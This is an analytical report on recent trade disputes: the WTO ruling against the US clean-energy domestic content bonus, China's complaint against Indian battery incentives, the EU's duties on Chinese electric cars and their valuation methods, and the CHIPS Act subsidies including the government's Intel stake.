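Take a solar farm that costs $100 million, of which $40 million goes on manufactured products. If it meets the Act's wage and training rules, the ordinary investment credit is 30 percent, or $30 million. The bonus adds ten percentage points, which brings the total to $40 million. At the 55 percent threshold, the developer must buy $22 million of its manufactured products from American factories, as well as all its structural steel. Suppose this adds $6 million to the cost. The 40 percent credit applies to the whole $106 million, so the developer pays $63.6 million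 after the credit, compared with $70 million if it buys abroad and takes the ordinary credit. Buying abroad becomes cheaper only if American goods add more than about $16.7 million. (The bonus on the production credit is smaller, at a tenth of the credit.)

Estimates of the Act's cost vary widely. Kanth (2026), in *US slams WTO after losing major clean energy dispute to China*, puts its climate subsidies at about $393 billion. Naidu cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $825 billion over ten years and a range of $936 billion to $1.97 trillion from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Naidu also describes the measure as a prohibited subsidy regime worth hundreds of billions. But these estimates include the ordinary credits, which the panel did not rule against. In the solar-farm example, the bonus makes up a quarter of the support.

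Developers could set the credit against their own taxes or sell it to another company for cash, and some bodies that pay no tax could claim it as a refund. According to *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou 2026), the panel found a financial contribution in all three cases. Sales were the least obvious case because the cash comes from a private buyer. But if a developer sells $40 million of credits for $37 million, the Treasury gives up $40 million in tax from the buyer, and the developer receives most of that value. The panel reasoned that the statute made such a transfer inevitable, so China did not need evidence of pressure on private companies of the kind the US Commerce Department had gathered about Hynix's banks.

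### China's claims and what the United States conceded

The WTO's *Request for Consultations by China* (2024) covers five tax credits: two for investment, two for production and one for buyers of clean cars. China said it supported climate subsidies that did not discriminate against imports. If China won, the United States could keep paying the solar farm $30 million, or raise the amount to $40 million for every developer, wherever they bought their steel.

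The car credit excluded vehicles with a "foreign entity of concern" in their supply chain. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which argues the country's trade cases, defended this exclusion under the security exception in its *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025). Congress then set the credit to end after 30 September 2025 in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law. China withdrew its claims about cars three days after that date, so the panel did not have to rule on the security argument.

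On the remaining four credits, the United States did not contest that the bonus violated the GATT, the TRIMs Agreement and the SCM Agreement. The panel still checked that China had made its case. The law distinguished between goods only by origin and gave developers a reason to prefer American ones, which was enough to breach national treatment and, automatically, the TRIMs Agreement. The panel also found from the law's text that the bonus was a subsidy that depended on using domestic goods. The Roosevelt Institute's *The World Trade Organization Rules Against Biden’s Clean Energy Law* calls this part of the ruling no surprise.

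### The public morals defence

Article XX of the GATT lists aims that can excuse a breach, including the protection of public morals. A member that invokes this aim must show that its measure was designed to protect public morals and is necessary to do so. It must also show that it does not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises a restriction on trade.

The United States argued that China had come to dominate renewable energy through conduct that violated American moral norms against unfair competition, forced labour, theft and coercion. It said the bonus would move orders to American factories and reduce American reliance on China, and was necessary because everything else had failed. It had used a similar defence for its tariffs on Chinese goods and lost in 2020.

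The panel asked the United States what it meant by the "non-market" practices of which it accused China. In its reply, reproduced in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Questions and Responses in DS623 on Non-Market Policies* (2025), the United States said that such practices displace the results of fair competition between market-oriented businesses. Its examples ranged from theft of trade secrets to state-directed investment. It said that China had put an estimated $50 billion into solar factories between 2000 and 2010 while recognising that there was already too much capacity. It also argued that China differed from the United States because it sought global dominance. The blog post asks in what sense American subsidies and tariffs do not also seek dominance, but suggests that a workable definition of the term might help the two countries compromise.

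China replied that purely economic concerns, and economic concerns that WTO agreements already address, are not moral ones. The EU, a third party in the case, agreed. This limit makes practical sense, because a government that could call a rival's subsidies immoral and respond with banned subsidies of its own would have little need for the remedies in the SCM Agreement, which require proof of harm.

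The panel gave the United States considerable freedom to define its own morals and accepted that a moral norm can have an economic side. It also accepted the norms against forced labour and theft, which China did not dispute, but found that the United States had not explained what the norm against coercion covered.

The dispute about unfair competition was closer. The United States pointed to its antitrust and consumer protection laws, and the panel agreed that a legal ban can be evidence of a moral norm. But those laws prohibit particular acts, such as monopolisation and deceptive business practices, and the United States had not explained why they also implied a moral objection to a government selecting an industry and directing investment into it. International statements it submitted, including one by the G7 trade ministers in 2022, described such policies as economic or security problems.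 The panel left open the possibility that a member could derive a broader norm from several laws if it showed that they were based on the same values.

### Chip and AI policy as evidence

China also argued that the United States engaged in the same conduct it called immoral. Its evidence included executive orders on American "dominance" in energy and artificial intelligence, the CHIPS and Science Act (the main American programme of chip subsidies), quotas for renewable fuel and subsidies for fossil fuels. Galbraith and Wu describe this evidence as uncontradicted. The panel concluded that the evidence "cast doubt on the existence of a broad and unitary public moral" against non-market conduct of every kind. The United States asked the panel to reconsider this passage before the report became final, but the panel maintained its conclusion.

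The panel used the CHIPS Act and American support for AI only as evidence of what Americans consider wrong. China had not challenged either in this case, and the panel did not rule on whether they are lawful.

Zhou concludes that a member cannot invoke public morals while adopting measures like those it condemns. Galbraith and Wu similarly treat consistency as a condition of moral credibility. Both arguments go somewhat further than the panel's finding requires, because a government can believe in a norm and still break it. The CHIPS Act weakened the American case because the United States had claimed a norm broad enough to condemn state support for favoured industries. The Act had no bearing on the norm against theft, which the panel accepted.

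### Why the bonus did not protect morals

The United States still had to show that it had designed the bonus to protect the two norms the panel had accepted. Neither the Act nor its regulations mentioned morals. The panel did not consider this omission decisive, and it also examined statements by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and members of the Senate. They had defended the law on grounds of energy security, reliable supply chains and American manufacturing.

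The structure of the bonus was even harder to reconcile with a moral purpose. A solar farm built with Chinese steel still receives its $30 million and misses only the extra $10 million. The panel concluded that the steel condition "does not, and cannot, express any kind of moral disapprobation". A developer might choose American steel just because the bonus was worth more than the additional cost. The condition also excluded steel from Japan, Canada and the EU, which the United States did not accuse of the same conduct. When the panel asked, the United States confirmed that the bonus was not meant to encourage production in allied countries.

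The rule on manufactured products was also inconsistent with the defence. Even at the strictest threshold, 45 percent of a project's manufactured products by cost could come from China, and the rule did not require any of them to be made without forced labour. The panel saw no rational connection between requiring a rising percentage of American content and a moral aim.

Naidu sees a risk here for governments that pay companies to change their behaviour instead of prohibiting what they object to. The risk is real but probably narrower than Naidu suggests. Congress could have denied the whole credit to any project that used goods made with forced labour, wherever they came from, and accepted goods from any supplier that could show it had not used forced labour. That would still have been a financial incentive, but one clearly tied to the moral objection, though it would not have reserved the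 extra orders for American factories.

The panel's method is more open to criticism. According to Galbraith and Wu, the panel had to choose between two tests. Under the more lenient one, a measure passes the first step if it is "not incapable of" protecting morals. The panel instead assessed the measure's actual purpose from its text, history and expected operation. Naidu traces this approach to a panel report on Colombian tariffs on clothing and footwear, which Colombia defended as a way to fight money laundering. In 2016 the Appellate Body reversed that panel's conclusion that Colombia had not designed the tariffs to protect morals, but Colombia still lost because it could not show that they were necessary. A working Appellate Body would therefore have had a serious legal question to decide in DS623, although the United States might well have failed to show necessity too.

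The panel found that the United States had not designed the bonus to protect morals, so it did not examine whether the bonus was necessary or whether it discriminated arbitrarily.

### Other defences and the reach of Article XX

Todd Tucker, a scholar at the Roosevelt Institute whom Naidu quotes, thinks the United States could have made better arguments. Article XX also covers measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources and to protect human, animal or plant life, and the Inflation Reduction Act was a climate law. In Tucker's view, the Trump administration "preferred to play a predictably losing hand" because it did not want to defend Biden's climate policies.

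An environmental defence would have suited the Act much better than a moral one, but the bonus would still have been difficult to justify. The ordinary credit already rewards a solar farm for replacing fossil fuels. Using steel from Ohio instead of Korea does not make the farm's electricity cleaner, and a developer that pays more for components may build less capacity with the same money. The United States could have argued that clean energy needs a supply chain that no single country can cut off, but it would then have had to explain why Canadian or Japanese components did not serve this aim. India had also made an energy-security argument in the solar-cell case, and it failed.

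Even a good environmental defence might not have been enough to keep the bonus, because it is disputed whether Article XX of the GATT can excuse a prohibited subsidy. Article XX provides that nothing "in this Agreement", meaning the GATT, prevents certain measures. The TRIMs Agreement expressly adopts the GATT's exceptions, but the SCM Agreement has no such clause. If Article XX does not apply to the SCM Agreement, the United States could have justified the bonus under the GATT and the TRIMs Agreement and still have had to withdraw it under the SCM Agreement.

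The United States argued in its first submission that the exceptions in GATT Article XX apply to the SCM Agreement, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S. Argument that GATT Article XX Applies to Non-GATT Goods Agreements* (2025). When the panel asked about the negotiating history, the United States replied that governments had built the SCM Agreement on existing GATT rules. Early in the talks, negotiators had worked from a list of problems with the subsidy rules and a checklist of issues to settle. The United States argued that nobody had wanted to remove the GATT exceptions, because neither document mentioned them. It also argued in the USTR's *United States Second Written Submission* (2025) that several provisions of the SCM Agreement connect it to Article XX.

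The negotiators may equally have said nothing because they never thought about the question. One of the American textual arguments relies on Article 32.1 and its footnote, but these cover what a government may do about another member's subsidy, not how it may justify its own. Article 8, the former safe harbour, also weakens the American position, because negotiators who believed that Article XX already protected environmental subsidies would have had less reason to write a separate, temporary exemption for some of them. In 2012, in a dispute over Chinese raw materials, the Appellate Body refused to apply Article XX to a commitment on export duties that China had made when it joined the WTO, because the commitment's wording did not allow for it. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog nevertheless expresses more sympathy for the American view than it suggests most people have.

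DS623 does little to settle whether Article XX extends to subsidies. The public morals defence failed on the facts, so the panel did not need to decide the question. Zhou does not report a ruling on it, nor do Galbraith and Wu or the Taiwanese case summary *簡介「美國－『降低通膨法』案」小組報告* (傅, 2026). A government that wants to defend a chip or AI subsidy under Article XX therefore cannot safely cite DS623 as a precedent.

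### The American reply and the credits since October

The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026, which it called "a reasonable deadline", according to Reuters' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). This allowed eight months, a generous reading of "without delay" given that earlier panels had often allowed 90 days.

The USTR (2026) replied the day the report came out. It said that WTO rules could not deal with "massive and harmful excess capacity" and that the panel had ignored the harm from China's industrial policies. It also said it was absurd for the panel to question whether Americans were concerned about fair competition.

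Part of this reply is unfair to the panel, which had to decide whether an American law broke the rules. The United States could have brought its own complaint about Chinese subsidies or imposed countervailing duties on the imports. The panel rejected only the very broad norm that the United States had claimed, and did not deny that Americans care about fair competition. The argument about excess capacity is stronger, because the SCM Agreement does not prohibit a country from building far more factories than the world needs, and by the time another government can prove harm, little of its own industry may be left to protect.

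The United States announced its appeal at the Dispute Settlement Body's meeting on 24 February 2026, and the chair removed the report from the agenda. China objected that the United States was appealing to a tribunal that could not hear the case. The United States complained that the panel had avoided meaningful findings on China's dominance in renewable energy.

Because of the appeal, the October deadline never became binding, and China could not ask for permission to retaliate. The United States appears not to have withdrawn the credits when the date passed. Congress had already cut them back for domestic reasons. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, wind and solar projects that begin construction after 4 July 2026 qualify only if they are in service by the end of 2027. Some other technologies remain eligible into the 2030s. The Act kept the domestic content bonus for projects that still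 qualify. A wind farm that opens in 2027 and meets the conditions can collect the production credit, including the bonus, until 2037.

Before the panel ruled, Congress repealed the car credit, one of the five credits China had challenged, and China dropped its claim against it. The repeal was part of a budget law and had nothing to do with the WTO.

### China's case against India

At the same February meeting, the WTO set up a panel on DS642, another Chinese complaint about local content. It concerns Indian incentives for advanced batteries, cars and car parts, and electric vehicles. SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026), a copy of the WTO's meeting summary, reports that India had blocked China's first request for a panel in January, which a member may do once. China claims the incentives violate national treatment and are prohibited local content subsidies,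 while India says they comply with WTO rules. The United States, which joined as a third party, told China to address its own excess capacity.

India has conceded nothing, and its conditions are less clear-cut than the American ones. Its battery programme requires companies to add at least 25 percent of a product's value in India within two years and 60 percent within five. A company that makes its own cells from imported materials adds value in India without buying anything from an Indian supplier. Article 3 does not prohibit a government from subsidising domestic production, so China may have to show that companies cannot meet the thresholds in practice unless they use Indian goods. This should be easier to show for higher thresholds. A battery maker can perhaps add 25 percent through its own assembly work, but it may not be able to add 60 percent if it imports its cathodes and other expensive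 materials.

The case is still at the panel stage. India does not take part in the substitute appeal arrangement, and it has appealed rulings on its sugar subsidies and its tariffs on technology products to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear them. India can appeal the same way if it loses to China.

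## The EU's duties on Chinese electric cars

In October 2024, the EU imposed countervailing duties of up to 35.3 percent on battery-electric cars made in China. The Hynix duties had concerned one company's rescue in a few large transactions, but Chinese carmakers had received many kinds of support over many years from banks, local governments and suppliers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had to convert all this support into one percentage for each company. China has challenged the result at the WTO (DS630), and a panel is still considering it.

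### The investigation and the rates

The European Commission opened its investigation on 4 October 2023 without an application from European carmakers, which the SCM Agreement allows in special circumstances. It justified this in the final regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2754* (2024), by the speed at which cheap Chinese cars were gaining market share while European industry was still switching to electric models. BYD, a large Chinese carmaker, objected that the evidence consisted of media reports, company accounts and findings about other industries. The Commission replied that BYD did not deny that the policies existed, only that they were binding on the car industry. The Commission kept the names of the European producers it examined secret because of the risk of retaliation.

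The Commission examined the Chinese groups BYD, Geely and SAIC in detail, and also examined Tesla's Shanghai factory at Tesla's request. The duties come on top of the EU's ordinary 10 percent tariff on cars.

| Producer | Countervailing duty | Total with the ordinary tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla (Shanghai) | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| BYD | 17.0% | 27.0% |
| Geely | 18.8% | 28.8% |
| Others that cooperated | 20.7% | 30.7% |
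| SAIC, and all that did not cooperate | 35.3% | 45.3% |

The countervailing duty on a BYD car with an import value of €20,000 is €3,400. The duties run for five years and cover electric cars with a range extender, but not hybrids, according to the law firm CMS's *Electric vehicles from China*. An importer can claim a refund by proving that its supplier received less support than the duty is set to offset.

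The 20.7 percent rate is an average for the three groups, weighted by size. China complained that the Commission had inflated it by leaving Tesla out of the sample. If Tesla had accounted for a third of the four companies' weight, for example, including it would have reduced the average to 16.4 percent. The Commission answered that Tesla's simple structure made it possible to examine the company but did not make it a suitable member of the sample at the outset.

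Many of the companies that pay the 20.7 percent rate are partly European. The regulation's list includes Chinese ventures of Volkswagen, BMW and Peugeot Citroën. Germany voted against the duties and lost, according to the accounting firm Deloitte.

### Putting a price on each kind of support

For each kind of support, the Commission needed a benchmark, meaning what the company would have paid or received without the government's help.

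| Support | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Loans | Interest that a borrower of the same risk would pay on a market |
| Bonds | Return that investors would demand from an issuer of the same risk |
| Land | Land prices outside China (in earlier Chinese cases, Taiwan's) |
| Batteries and battery materials | Prices free of Chinese government influence |
| Tax relief | Tax due under the ordinary rules |
| Grants | Zero, so the whole grant is a benefit |

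Grants and tax relief are the easiest subsidies to value. China's corporate tax rate is ordinarily 25 percent but 15 percent for approved high-technology companies, so an approved company with taxable profits of 1 billion yuan saves 100 million. Loans, land and batteries are harder to value because the company paid for them, and the Commission did not trust the Chinese prices.

Chinese agencies had given the sampled groups the top credit rating, AAA. The Commission considered such ratings unreliable. It said that foreign agencies rated only a tiny share of the market and raised their ratings for companies that the Chinese government considered strategic. The Commission therefore started from BB, a rating for fairly risky borrowers, and lowered BYD and Geely to B. Geely had short-term cash problems and had taken out loans to replace older ones. For BYD, the Commission cited a "very high debt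 to equity ratio" of 0.78.

The BYD figure is a weak basis for the lower rating. Taken literally, it means 78 cents of debt for every euro of shareholders' capital, or 44 percent of the two combined, which is not alarming for a carmaker. The Commission also called it "a debt level of almost 80%", which would be a much heavier debt load if it meant the share of BYD's assets financed with debt. When BYD asked for the criteria behind its rating, the Commission replied that no international standard exists and that it had combined financial ratios with a judgment about a volatile, highly competitive industry.

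The Commission turned a rating into an interest rate by measuring how much more American companies with that rating pay on their bonds than safer ones do, and raising the Chinese lending rate in the same proportion. Suppose safe American bonds yield 5 percent, BB bonds 6.5 and B bonds 8, and the Chinese lending rate is 4 percent. The benchmark is then 5.2 percent for a BB company and 6.4 for a B company. If a carmaker has borrowed 10 billion yuan at 3.5 percent, its first-year benefit is 170 million yuan with a BB rating and 290 million with a B, so one disputed step in the rating raises the subsidy by about 70 percent.

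SAIC wanted the Commission to add the premium to the rate SAIC had been paying, which would have started the calculation from the rate under suspicion.

Under Article 14 of the SCM Agreement, investigators compare the price of goods and land with market conditions "in the country of provision". But in a 2004 ruling on American duties on Canadian timber, the WTO's Appellate Body let investigators use outside prices, provided they adjust them to local conditions, where the government dominates a market so much that it distorts private prices too. The Appellate Body accepted the same principle for Chinese interest rates in 2011. In 2019 it added that investigators must explain how the government distorts prices, because a large state share of the market does not prove distortion by itself.

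Using prices outside China as a benchmark can count a real cost advantage as a subsidy. Suppose a battery sells for €5,000 in China and €7,000 elsewhere, and the Chinese maker saves €1,200 through larger factories and cheaper processing. At most €800 of the gap can come from the government, but an unadjusted benchmark counts the full €2,000 as a subsidy. The risk is serious for batteries because China makes most of the world's supply and has the most experience making them cheaply.

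### When a state-owned company is a public body

Cheap loans or batteries from a state-owned company count as government support if the company is a "public body", a term that WTO tribunals have had to define.

Two panels, in 2005 and 2010, treated any entity that a government controls as a public body. Under that test, majority ownership was almost enough to make a company a public body. The Appellate Body rejected the test in 2011, in a Chinese complaint about American duties (DS379). It held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. Ownership is relevant evidence, but investigators must also look at what the entity does and how far the government controls its conduct.

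The same ruling shows how much depends on the evidence. The US Commerce Department had classed both Chinese state banks and state-owned suppliers of steel, rubber and petrochemicals as public bodies. The Appellate Body upheld the finding on the banks because Chinese law required them to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy and the department had other evidence that they did. It rejected the finding on the suppliers because the department had relied mainly on ownership. In 2014 it also rejected an American finding that an Indian mining company was a public body, although the company was almost entirely state-owned. A 2019 ruling made this easier for investigators by holding that, once they have shown that an entity has governmental authority, they need not link each sale or loan to a particular government function.

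The United States has never accepted the Appellate Body's 2011 test. The USTR's *European Union*, a submission in the electric-car case, argues that governments and public bodies share "the ability to convey the economic resources of the public". Suppose Norland owns 90 percent of a power company that sells electricity to a chip factory below the market price. On the American view, the company is a public body because it is giving away public money. Under the Appellate Body's test, Westmark must also prove that the company performs a governmental function, or that officials told it to sell cheaply.

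The American test would make it harder for a government to hide subsidies behind companies it owns. Its critics fear that it would treat every state-owned company as part of the state, even one that operates like any other business. The benefit requirement partly addresses this worry, because a state-owned company that charges market prices confers no benefit. But that depends on measuring market prices fairly. If investigators replace domestic prices with higher foreign ones, an ordinary sale by a state-owned company can look like a subsidy. In that case, the narrower test of a public body gives exporters protection they would otherwise lack.

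### Banks, battery makers and missing answers

The Commission tried to satisfy the 2011 test by identifying a governmental function. It found that state-owned banks provided preferential finance to industries that Chinese plans encouraged, including electric cars, under laws and policies it called a "normative framework". It pointed out that the sampled groups had borrowed at rates close to or below the loan prime rate, which is meant to be the rate for the best customers. As a fallback, it found that the government had entrusted or directed these banks.

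China objected that the policies also required banks to follow the market and let their managers refuse loans. This is a reasonable objection to the documents, but the best evidence would have been the banks' own credit assessments, which the Commission didn't get. The Chinese government did not forward the Commission's questionnaire to the banks, and only the Export-Import Bank of China cooperated, in part.

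Article 12.7 of the SCM Agreement allows investigators to rely on "facts available" when a government or company withholds necessary information. Without this rule, a government could defeat an investigation by not answering. Investigators must choose facts that reasonably replace the missing information, and may not use them to punish whoever withheld it. The Commission used policy documents, the carmakers' loan records and its findings in earlier cases.

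The Commission's case against private banks is weaker. It reasoned that the same framework applied to them and that they lent on similar terms. China replied that banks in a competitive market would also lend on similar terms. The similarity is consistent with both explanations, so it proves little without other evidence. In the Hynix case, by contrast, the Commerce Department had evidence of pressure on particular banks. China also argued that entrustment and direction require formal delegation or command, an interpretation that the Appellate Body had found too narrow in the Hynix case.

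The finding on batteries is probably the one most open to challenge on this issue. The Commission treated low prices for batteries and their materials as government support, although private suppliers are important in that market. CATL, the largest battery maker, is private and was among those that commented on the findings. Industrial plans that encourage battery production do not by themselves show that a supplier gave up revenue on the state's behalf, and a supplier may cut its prices because its competitors do. The 2011 ruling is an awkward precedent for the EU because it accepted the finding on banks but rejected the one on suppliers.

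### A threat of injury

The Commission concluded that the imports threatened to injure European carmakers, not that they had already done so. It therefore did not collect the provisional duties it had announced in July 2024, as the Commission's *EU Commission imposes countervailing duties on imports of battery electric vehicles* confirms. The SCM Agreement normally allows a duty based on a threat of injury only from the date of the final decision.

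To connect the threat to Chinese cars, the Commission calculated a correlation of −0.78 between the quarterly market shares of European producers and Chinese imports. A correlation of −1 would mean that one share always fell by a fixed amount for each point the other rose. But two large shares of the same market tend to move in opposite directions whatever the cause. The correlation would be much the same if buyers had chosen Chinese cars for their batteries or software, so it is weak evidence about the effect of subsidies.

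### China's case at the WTO

China requested consultations on 4 November 2024, a few days after the duties took effect. ABS News Service's *China Initiates Dispute Complaint on EU Definitive Anti-subsidy Duties on Electric Vehicles* (2024) reports that China claims the EU wrongly classed the Chinese programmes as subsidies and breached the SCM Agreement and Article VI of the GATT. The talks failed, and the WTO's *Constitution of the Panel Established at the Request of China* records that members set up a panel on 25 April 2025.

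Seventeen other members have joined as third parties. The USTR's *U.S. Third Party Submission* (2026) partly addresses the duty rate for companies that the Commission did not examine individually. The *Third Party Oral Statement of Australia* (2026), which Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) ​published from the panel's first meeting with the parties in July 2026, addresses public bodies and the use of facts available. RegFollower, a regulatory news service, does not expect a ruling until mid-2027, when the duties will have less than two and a half years left to run.

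The EU and China agreed, in the WTO's *Agreed Procedures for Arbitration under Article 25 of the DSU*, to send any appeal in this case to arbitrators. The loser therefore cannot block the panel's ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members.

Türkiye took a shorter route than the EU by adding 40 percent to its customs duties on Chinese electric cars. In July 2026, a WTO panel found these additional duties inconsistent with trade rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO sides with China over Türkiye in electric car trade case* (2026). An investigation like the Commission's takes a year and thousands of pages of evidence, but it gives the importing country a legal basis for charging more than its agreed tariff.

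### Retaliation and minimum prices

China opened an anti-subsidy case against European dairy products and anti-dumping cases against European brandy and pork, claiming that exporters were selling the brandy and pork below their normal prices. In July 2025 it imposed duties of 27.7 to 34.9 percent on brandy, but exempted producers that agreed to minimum prices. That December it imposed duties of 4.9 to 19.8 percent on pork. China treated these as ordinary trade cases, but their timing and targets made them look like retaliation.

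Chinese carmakers also offered the EU minimum prices in place of the duties. Pekingnology's *EU's Technical difficulties for price undertaking in EV deal* explains why the Commission refused in 2024. Cars differ widely in price and specification, and a company with many models and sales channels can keep to the minimum on one car while quietly discounting something else for the buyer.

The first deal was with Volkswagen. Its joint venture in Anhui exports a single model to the EU, the Cupra Tavascan, which had faced a total tariff of 30.7 percent, according to Catalan News' *EU lifts tariffs on Seat's Cupra Tavascan after deal with Volkswagen* (2026). The Commission accepted a minimum price, import limits and promises to invest in the EU. Caixin Global's *VW China Venture Secures First EU Tariff Exemption With EV Price Pledge* (2026) reports that customs can charge the duty retroactively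 if the company breaks the terms.

China complained that the European Commission was negotiating with individual companies after the Chinese industry had proposed a collective solution. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/330* (2026), the Commission answered that Volkswagen had made the only formal offer since the duties began. It refused to publish confidential details of the offer.

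A minimum price may cost European buyers as much as a duty, but the extra money goes to the exporter instead of the public budget. On a car with an import value of €30,000, a 20.7 percent duty raises €6,210 in public revenue, which the company would keep if it raised its price by that amount instead. Minimum prices therefore appeal to exporters and can leave a subsidised company with a larger profit on each car than before. The investment promises are also hard to explain as a remedy for subsidised prices, and they give the EU some of the factories it wants under its industrial policy.

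### The shift to hybrids

The duties left out hybrids, and China has since sold far more plug-in hybrids to Europe, as n-tv's *EU einigt sich mit Peking auf Obergrenze für Hybridauto-Importe* (2026) notes. EU imports of Chinese hybrids rose from 107,000 in 2024 to 302,000 in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in Xinhua's *China-EU consensus on vehicle trade averts escalation of trade frictions* (2026). Chinese makers might have exported more hybrids anyway because demand was growing, but the duties on electric cars gave them a strong reason to export hybrids instead.

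For hybrids, the EU used a safeguard instead of another subsidy investigation. A safeguard temporarily limits a surge of imports, and it requires evidence of harm to domestic producers but not of subsidies or unfair pricing. After an understanding with China in October 2026, the Commission imposed import quotas from 1 December for up to 200 days. The quotas apply to hybrids from every country (EUbusiness, *Commission imposes provisional import quotas on hybrid cars*, 2026).

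China's quota is 192,000 cars, the largest of any country and equivalent to 350,000 a year. A Chinese industry official quoted in *China clinches top hybrid car export quota under EU’s provisional measures* (Li, 2026) says the EU first proposed a formula that would have allowed only 70,000. *China agrees to curb hybrid car exports to the EU* (Popa, 2026) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the understanding could cut China's exports by more than half. The quota exceeds the 2025 total, so his estimate can be true only relative to the much higher volumes that the EU expected without a limit. Japan, Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom complained at the WTO that the EU had settled matters with China before opening the investigation.

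The duties on electric cars remain in force. In October, China's commerce ministry said that the EU would continue to process minimum-price offers and other reviews.

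## The US CHIPS Act tested against the rules

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for chip production and research in the United States. China has protested against the Act, but no WTO member has filed a complaint about it, so no panel has ruled on its grants, loans, tax credit and share purchases. A complainant could identify this support much more easily than the European Commission could identify China's support for carmakers, because a statute authorises it and the Commerce Department announces the recipients. It would be much harder for the complainant to prove that the support has harmed anyone.

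### Grants, loans and a tax credit

Kim's *Chip Security*, a study of the Act under WTO law, reports that $39 billion of the funding is for factories and most of the rest is for research. A grant generally covers 5 to 15 percent of a project's cost, and grants, loans and loan guarantees together may not exceed 35 percent. By August 2024, the Commerce Department had preliminary agreements with fifteen chipmakers for more than $30 billion in grants and nearly $29 billion in loans. The largest of these grants were for Intel ($8.5 billion), the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC ($6.6 billion), Samsung ($6.4 billion) and Micron ($6.1 billion). Some final awards were smaller, including Intel's (about $7.9 billion) and Samsung's ($4.7 billion). When President Biden left office in January 2025, final awards totaled about $33 billion.

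The tax credit is probably worth more than the grants. It originally covered 25 percent of the cost of building and equipping a factory for chips or chipmaking machines. In 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act raised this to 35 percent for property that enters service after that year, provided construction begins by the end of 2026. The Congressional Budget Office had expected the credit to cost about $25 billion. But according to Kim, companies had announced projects worth $447 billion by 2024. If only half of that spending qualifies, the credit will cost $56 billion at the old rate and $78 billion at the new one.

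When TSMC won its CHIPS Act grant, it planned to spend about $65 billion on three factories in Phoenix, Arizona.

| Support for the three factories | Amount | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $6.6 billion | 10% |
| Tax credit at 25 percent, if all spending qualifies | $16.3 billion | 25% |
| Total | $22.9 billion | 35% |

At the new credit rate, the total would be 45 percent. The real share is lower than these maximums because land and some other costs do not qualify. TSMC could also borrow $5 billion from the government, but only the interest it saves counts as a benefit. If the loan's interest rate is one percentage point below the market rate, TSMC would save $50 million in the first year.

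Cytera (2026) notes in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* that TSMC has since raised its American plans to $165 billion. The grant is 4 percent of that sum, but the credit grows with the investment. Another $100 billion of qualifying spending would earn TSMC $35 billion in credits, almost as much as Congress set aside for all the factory grants.

Companies that take the grants accept limits on their business in China. For ten years, they may not expand the capacity of an existing Chinese chip factory by more than 5 percent. They may not do joint research on sensitive technology with a "foreign entity of concern" or license such technology to one. The term covers companies that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. These companies can't receive grants. The Commerce Department can reclaim the whole grant from a company that breaks these limits.

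### What the government paid for Intel

In August 2025, the Trump administration turned most of Intel's award into a shareholding. Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. The money came from $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The government also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business.

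Buying shares is a financial contribution, but under the test that Japan had to apply to the rescue of Hynix, it confers a benefit only if a private investor would not have paid as much. Four days before the government's deal with Intel, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to buy $2 billion of new Intel shares at $23 each, which provides an unusually good comparison. At that price, the government's shares were worth almost $10 billion, about $1.1 billion more than it paid. On these figures, the purchase gave Intel no benefit.

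A complainant could reply that SoftBank's price already reflected the prospect of government support. News of a possible government stake had come out the week before, and government backing may also have made private terms look commercial in the Hynix case. If an investor who expected no government help would have paid only $18 a share, the government would have overpaid by $2.47 a share, giving Intel a benefit of $1.07 billion. The complainant would need evidence for that lower price, and the warrant would weaken its case because it gave the government something of value that SoftBank did not get.

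The deal therefore probably reduced the subsidy. Before August 2025, Intel was entitled to $8.9 billion without giving up any shares. Afterwards, it had to give up nearly a tenth of the company and still do the Secure Enclave work. The $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received remains a subsidy. The government also gave up its right to reclaim that money or share in the profits, which is a further benefit to Intel that is hard to value.

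Court documents support the view that these terms were not generous. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's board minutes record that the directors found the proposed terms unattractive, although they may have been comparing them with a free grant rather than a sale to private investors. An Intel shareholder is suing the board and the department, alleging that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers say that the company negotiated and won improvements, including immediate payment. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

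### Later share purchases

The Commerce Department has since asked for shares in return for much smaller research awards. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that the department moved to take a $150 million stake in xLight, a laser start-up, in December 2025. In 2026, it attached the same condition to planned funding of up to $100 million for the quantum-computing company Rigetti (National Institute of Standards and Technology [NIST], 2026) and to an award for SandboxAQ, which uses AI to search for new materials. In July, NIST, the part of the department that runs the programme, announced letters of intent for a further $874 million to seven companies, including up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to build optical links into AI processors and $245 million for Kepler to develop AI memory (*Department of Commerce Announces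 Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*). The department still had to review these before it made final awards. In October, it announced up to $389 million for research by four makers of power semiconductors, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).

Cytera welcomes the shift from factories to the parts that connect and feed AI processors, and writes that the July funding avoids permanent state ownership. But the department takes a stake in each of the seven companies. Senator Todd Young, who drafted the basis of the CHIPS Act, said after the Intel deal that the law was never meant to let the government take major stakes in companies.

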